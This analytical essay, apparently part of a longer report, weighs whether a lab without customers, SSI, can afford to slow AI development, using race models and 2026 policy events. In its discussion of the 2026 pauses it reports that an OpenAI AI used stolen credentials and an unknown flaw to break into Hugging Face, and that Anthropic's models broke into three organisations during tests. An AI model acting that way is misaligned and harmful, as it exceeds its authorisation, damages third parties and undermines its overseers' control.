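SSI could deal with much of this voluntarily. It could test its systems before each large increase in computing power and before using them for its own research, and let outsiders check the results. Having no launch dates would make that easier. But no customer would complain if it didn't, and the laws described above mostly wouldn't require it.

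The table lists the ways in which selling products can change a lab's safety margin.

| Channel | Effect of selling on the safety margin | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch dates and rivals' releases | Smaller | Moderate. Several insiders describe it and OpenAI concedes part of it, but they all describe one company. |
| Staff and chips moved to products | Smaller | Fairly weak. It rests mainly on former employees' accounts. |
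| Sales targets | Smaller | Weak. The reasoning is plausible, but the effect on testing is hard to see. |
| Training for good scores at launch | Smaller, because tests become less informative | Weak. It is Sutskever's impression of other companies. |
| Customers who leave after failures | Larger for faults that customers notice | Weak for catastrophic risks, which fall mainly on others. |
| Lawsuits | Larger for ordinary harms | Weak for disasters too big for a company to pay for. |
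| Outside tests and system cards | Larger | Moderate. Outsiders have used them to find gaps, but their effect on companies' decisions is uncertain. |
| Faults found in use | Larger for later systems | Strong for aircraft and software, uncertain for superintelligence. |
| Legal duties that depend on revenue or release | Larger | Strong that the duties exist, but it is too early to know how much they change. |

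## Whether a lab without customers can afford to slow down

A lab that sells nothing can stop training a model without losing a sale or breaking a contract. If SSI thought its next system needed another six months of testing, it could delay the system that long. By this argument, labs without products can slow down more easily than any other lab, even if few laws require them to.

The argument is partly right, but it overstates how much a pause harms a company that sells products. Such a company can keep selling its existing models while it pauses training. It loses customers only if rivals release something better in the meantime, and until then its sales help pay for the pause.

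### What waiting costs

Suppose two labs each have $6 billion in the bank and spend $2 billion a year. One has no revenue, and the other earns $1.5 billion a year from customers. If both pause for six months and keep their staff and chips, the lab without customers uses up $1 billion, while the seller uses up $250 million. The seller would use up as much only if the pause cost it half a year's sales. A seller that has borrowed heavily to build data centres could be in a much worse position, since a small fall in sales might leave it unable to pay its debts.

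A lab that sells products can slow down training and use the freed chips to serve more customers. A lab without customers can use them for safety research, which is better for safety but brings in no money. It then has to persuade its investors that the time was well spent, without any sales to show them.

A lab that slows down also risks falling behind its competitors and, as a result, losing some of its researchers and its access to chips. Slowing down could be especially awkward for SSI just as the computing power from its deal with Nvidia arrives.

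Having no customers probably makes a short pause easier, because nobody outside the lab is waiting for a release, but it may make a long pause harder, because the lab has to fund itself from savings.

### When only one lab slows down

Gan calculates what happens in the three-lab race if one lab commits to a slower pace and the other two respond. All three start with half their computing power in capability research and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

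| Slower lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three follow the same limit | Part of the limit's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In Gan's model, one lab out of three that slows down alone achieves a little under a third of the benefit of a rule for everyone. Gan stresses how much smaller that benefit is, but it is still substantial. SSI would probably achieve less, because the labs in Gan's model are all the same size and equally dangerous, while SSI has much less computing power than the leaders.

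When one lab falls back, its rivals don't have to slow down. Each rival becomes more likely to win, which affects its incentive to hurry in two opposite ways. Its expected payoff is larger, so a month's delay reduces that payoff by a smaller proportion. But a month's lead shifts the odds most when a lab's chance of winning is near 50 per cent, and when one of three labs falls back, the other two are close to that.

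Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize, Π, compared with A, what a lab is worth whoever wins. If one of N level labs slows down a little, the others slow down too when

Π/A > N(N − 2)

and speed up when Π/A is smaller. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times the fallback. With four labs it has to be worth more than eight times, and with five, fifteen times. With two labs, any prize is enough. Gan's main case has three labs and a prize of exactly three times the fallback, so a small act of restraint gets no response. A large one does make the rivals slow down, as the table shows.

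This condition works against a lab that hopes to lead by example. A rival with a profitable business has a lot to fall back on, so it is more likely to speed up when another lab slows down. A rival whose only possible payoff is the prize would slow down too, at least in this model.

Gan doesn't report how much a lab loses by slowing down, but this can be calculated from the formulas. The next table shows how a lab's expected payoff changes when it slows down and its rivals respond. It compares a lab with Gan's fallback, a lab with no fallback, and a lab whose founder wants the world to get through safely and doesn't mind who wins.

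| Slower lab's research share | Its chance of winning | With a fallback | With no fallback | Indifferent to who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | −2% | −28% | +24% |
| 5% | 14% | −4% | −42% | +34% |
| 0.06% | 1% | −21% | −94% | +53% |

A lab with a fallback can slow down a lot and lose little expected payoff, because the lower risk of catastrophe nearly makes up for its smaller chance of winning. A lab with no fallback loses more than a quarter of its expected payoff even in the mildest case. If it slows to the pace that would be best for all three labs together, it loses nearly all of it, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles.

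SSI probably falls between these cases, so whether it can slow down depends more on what its founders and investors want than on whether it has customers.

### Why a pledge would not hold

Suppose all three labs promised to keep to the slow common pace. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative danger by only 0.25 percentage points, and a lab that broke its promise by arriving a month early would bear a third of the added danger. It would gain 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff, 33 times what it would lose. Each lab can work out that the others have the same temptation.

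Gan therefore concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so no lab can respond to a broken promise by speeding up later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms can respond this way, and the threat sometimes keeps them to a safe pace without a law. Gan's result therefore applies best to promises that nobody can check, such as one made by a lab that never shows outsiders its work.

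### Publishing every finding at once

In the same model, labs would slow down even without a rule on speed if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would then share a single frontier, which would remove both forces that make them hurry too much.

When labs share all their findings, none can get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears. The hazard externality disappears too. Under secrecy, a lab that speeds up gets all of the time it saves but bears only a third of the danger it adds. Under full sharing, its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much, so it gets a third of the benefit and a third of the danger, and balances the two as the whole industry would. The labs' average research share falls to 0.06 per cent, the same as under a common rule.

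Gan gives three reasons why publication would have less effect in practice than in the model. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to hurry with that part. Foreign labs, which the model leaves out, could also use the findings. Another problem is that a less scrupulous outsider could use a published method to build something dangerous.

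Such an agreement would hurt SSI more than a company with customers, which could publish its methods and still earn money from its service, brand and data centres. SSI's investors have paid mainly for a research idea that nobody else has, and publication would give it away. Without products, SSI can keep the idea secret more easily, but more of the company's value also depends on that secrecy.

### Sharing the prize

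A windfall clause asks a lab to give away part of any enormous profit but lets it keep its secrets. Bova and colleagues assume that everyone in the race signs, and that the clause takes effect only once they all have. This condition protects a lab from giving away its profits while its rivals keep theirs, but it also lets one secretive lab block the clause by refusing to sign.

In their version of the Armstrong model, a pledge to give away a fraction τ of the prize changes enmity from e to

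e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d is how bad a donation seems to the lab, from 0 if it values the money as much as its own profit to 1 if the money might as well be lost.

With the same range of capabilities as in the earlier table for this model, two labs with enmity 1 that know each other's capability face an average disaster risk of 67 per cent without a clause. If both pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk to 49 per cent. Each lab's expected payoff rises by two-thirds, even though the winner gives half the prize away, because disaster is less likely to destroy the prize. With five labs, the risk falls only from 83 to 73 per cent, but the expected payoff triples. This fits Bova and colleagues' finding that labs gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous.

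Bova and colleagues also find that labs rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. A harder problem is that the winner might be powerful enough to ignore the courts. The researchers recognise this danger, but reply only that labs have a strong incentive to find a way to make their promises believable.

The result also depends on someone at the lab caring where the money goes. If d is 1, the clause doesn't change enmity, because it shrinks what the winner and the loser get in the same proportion. Investors who want only a return would be close to this case, so a clause would have more effect at a lab controlled by its founders than at one controlled by its investors.

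Gan's model gives more reason for optimism about such investors, provided the lab has a fallback that the pledge doesn't affect. If the prize shrinks from three times the value of the fallback to the same value, the research share falls from 50 to 8.4 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Labs could shrink the prize this much by giving away two-thirds of it, even to causes they didn't value. But a lab with no fallback would hurry as much as before, because the smaller prize would still be all it had to hope for. If SSI's investors believe the company has no fallback, a windfall clause would slow its rivals more than it would slow SSI.

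### Companies with customers that held back in 2026

Having customers does not make restraint impossible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have customers and both held back in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. On 28 September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

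OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. It could hardly ignore such behaviour after announcing in July that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers would have cared too, since few businesses want an AI that exceeds its instructions. The halt therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would give up sales to prevent a danger its customers didn't care about.

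Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that Dario Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from teams that train its models or run them for users, and was moving more than 100 others. Even so, the delay followed incidents earlier that year. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

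Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. By Gan's formula, though, if one of three evenly matched labs delays by six weeks, its chance of winning falls only from 33 to 31 per cent. Anthropic could also easily afford to wait, because it had raised $81 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Investors presumably paid so much partly because Anthropic had customers. Its products therefore helped to fund the delay, although they may also make a longer one more costly.

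Visible caution can also be good for business. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September call for a slowdown as marketing before the share sale, though Alberto himself took Amodei at his word. If customers or shareholders reward caution, selling products could encourage a company to hold back. But they can only reward what they see, so this would favour announced delays over less visible work.

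The pauses were also short, and neither company stopped selling its existing models. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, the AI commentator who wrote *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was calling the latest frontier model. The pauses show that a company with products can hold back, but not whether it would wait a year while a rival took its business.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

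In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he wanted a slower pace because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

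Amodei blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse, and hoped that companies could gain time together without "sacrificing commercial advantage". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) argues against a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A lab with no customers could share that fear, and an agreement among American companies would not remove it.

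Sam Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right" but committed to nothing. Employees at the leading labs had already called for the ability to slow AI development, in an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatures.

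In his second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, as well as before selling them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could block training or use if a model's abilities ran too far ahead of its safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic plans to try waiting only 14 days.

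Unlike the state laws that depend on revenue, these principles could apply to a lab like SSI before it sold anything. The waiting period might even cost such a lab more than it would cost a seller. A seller could earn money during the wait by letting customers use the new model, if the model passed the other tests. A lab going straight to superintelligence could only study the model, which would be good for safety, but the lab would have to pay two or three months of expenses from its savings each time.

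Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI. Such a ban would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with their current products but stop SSI from making the only product it has ever planned.

### What companies have agreed to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, calls for four layers of protection at each company that signed it: internal controls on its models, a team that checks that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Amodei welcomed it, but according to InfoCom he also argued that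 a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six people from METR office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

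Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. thezvi concludes that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised. SSI would have no customer data to protect, but it would share the worry about trade secrets, probably more strongly. Six evaluators would also equal more than a tenth of its staff of just over 50.

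The six companies that signed the accord all sell AI services or chips. SSI's absence is weak evidence about its intentions, since the White House may not have invited it. It is unclear whether SSI, or any other lab that sells nothing, has let in outside evaluators or published a detailed safety policy. SSI's short founding statement is too vague to count as such a policy.

This silence limits what SSI's restraint could achieve, even if SSI is very careful. Amodei hopes that good practices will spread between companies, and says he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He admits this works best for a leading company, and thezvi worries that recruits may say what Anthropic wants to hear. A lab without customers can still influence others in this way, because it competes with them for researchers. But outsiders have to know about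 its practices, and SSI could publish a safety policy without revealing how its AI works.
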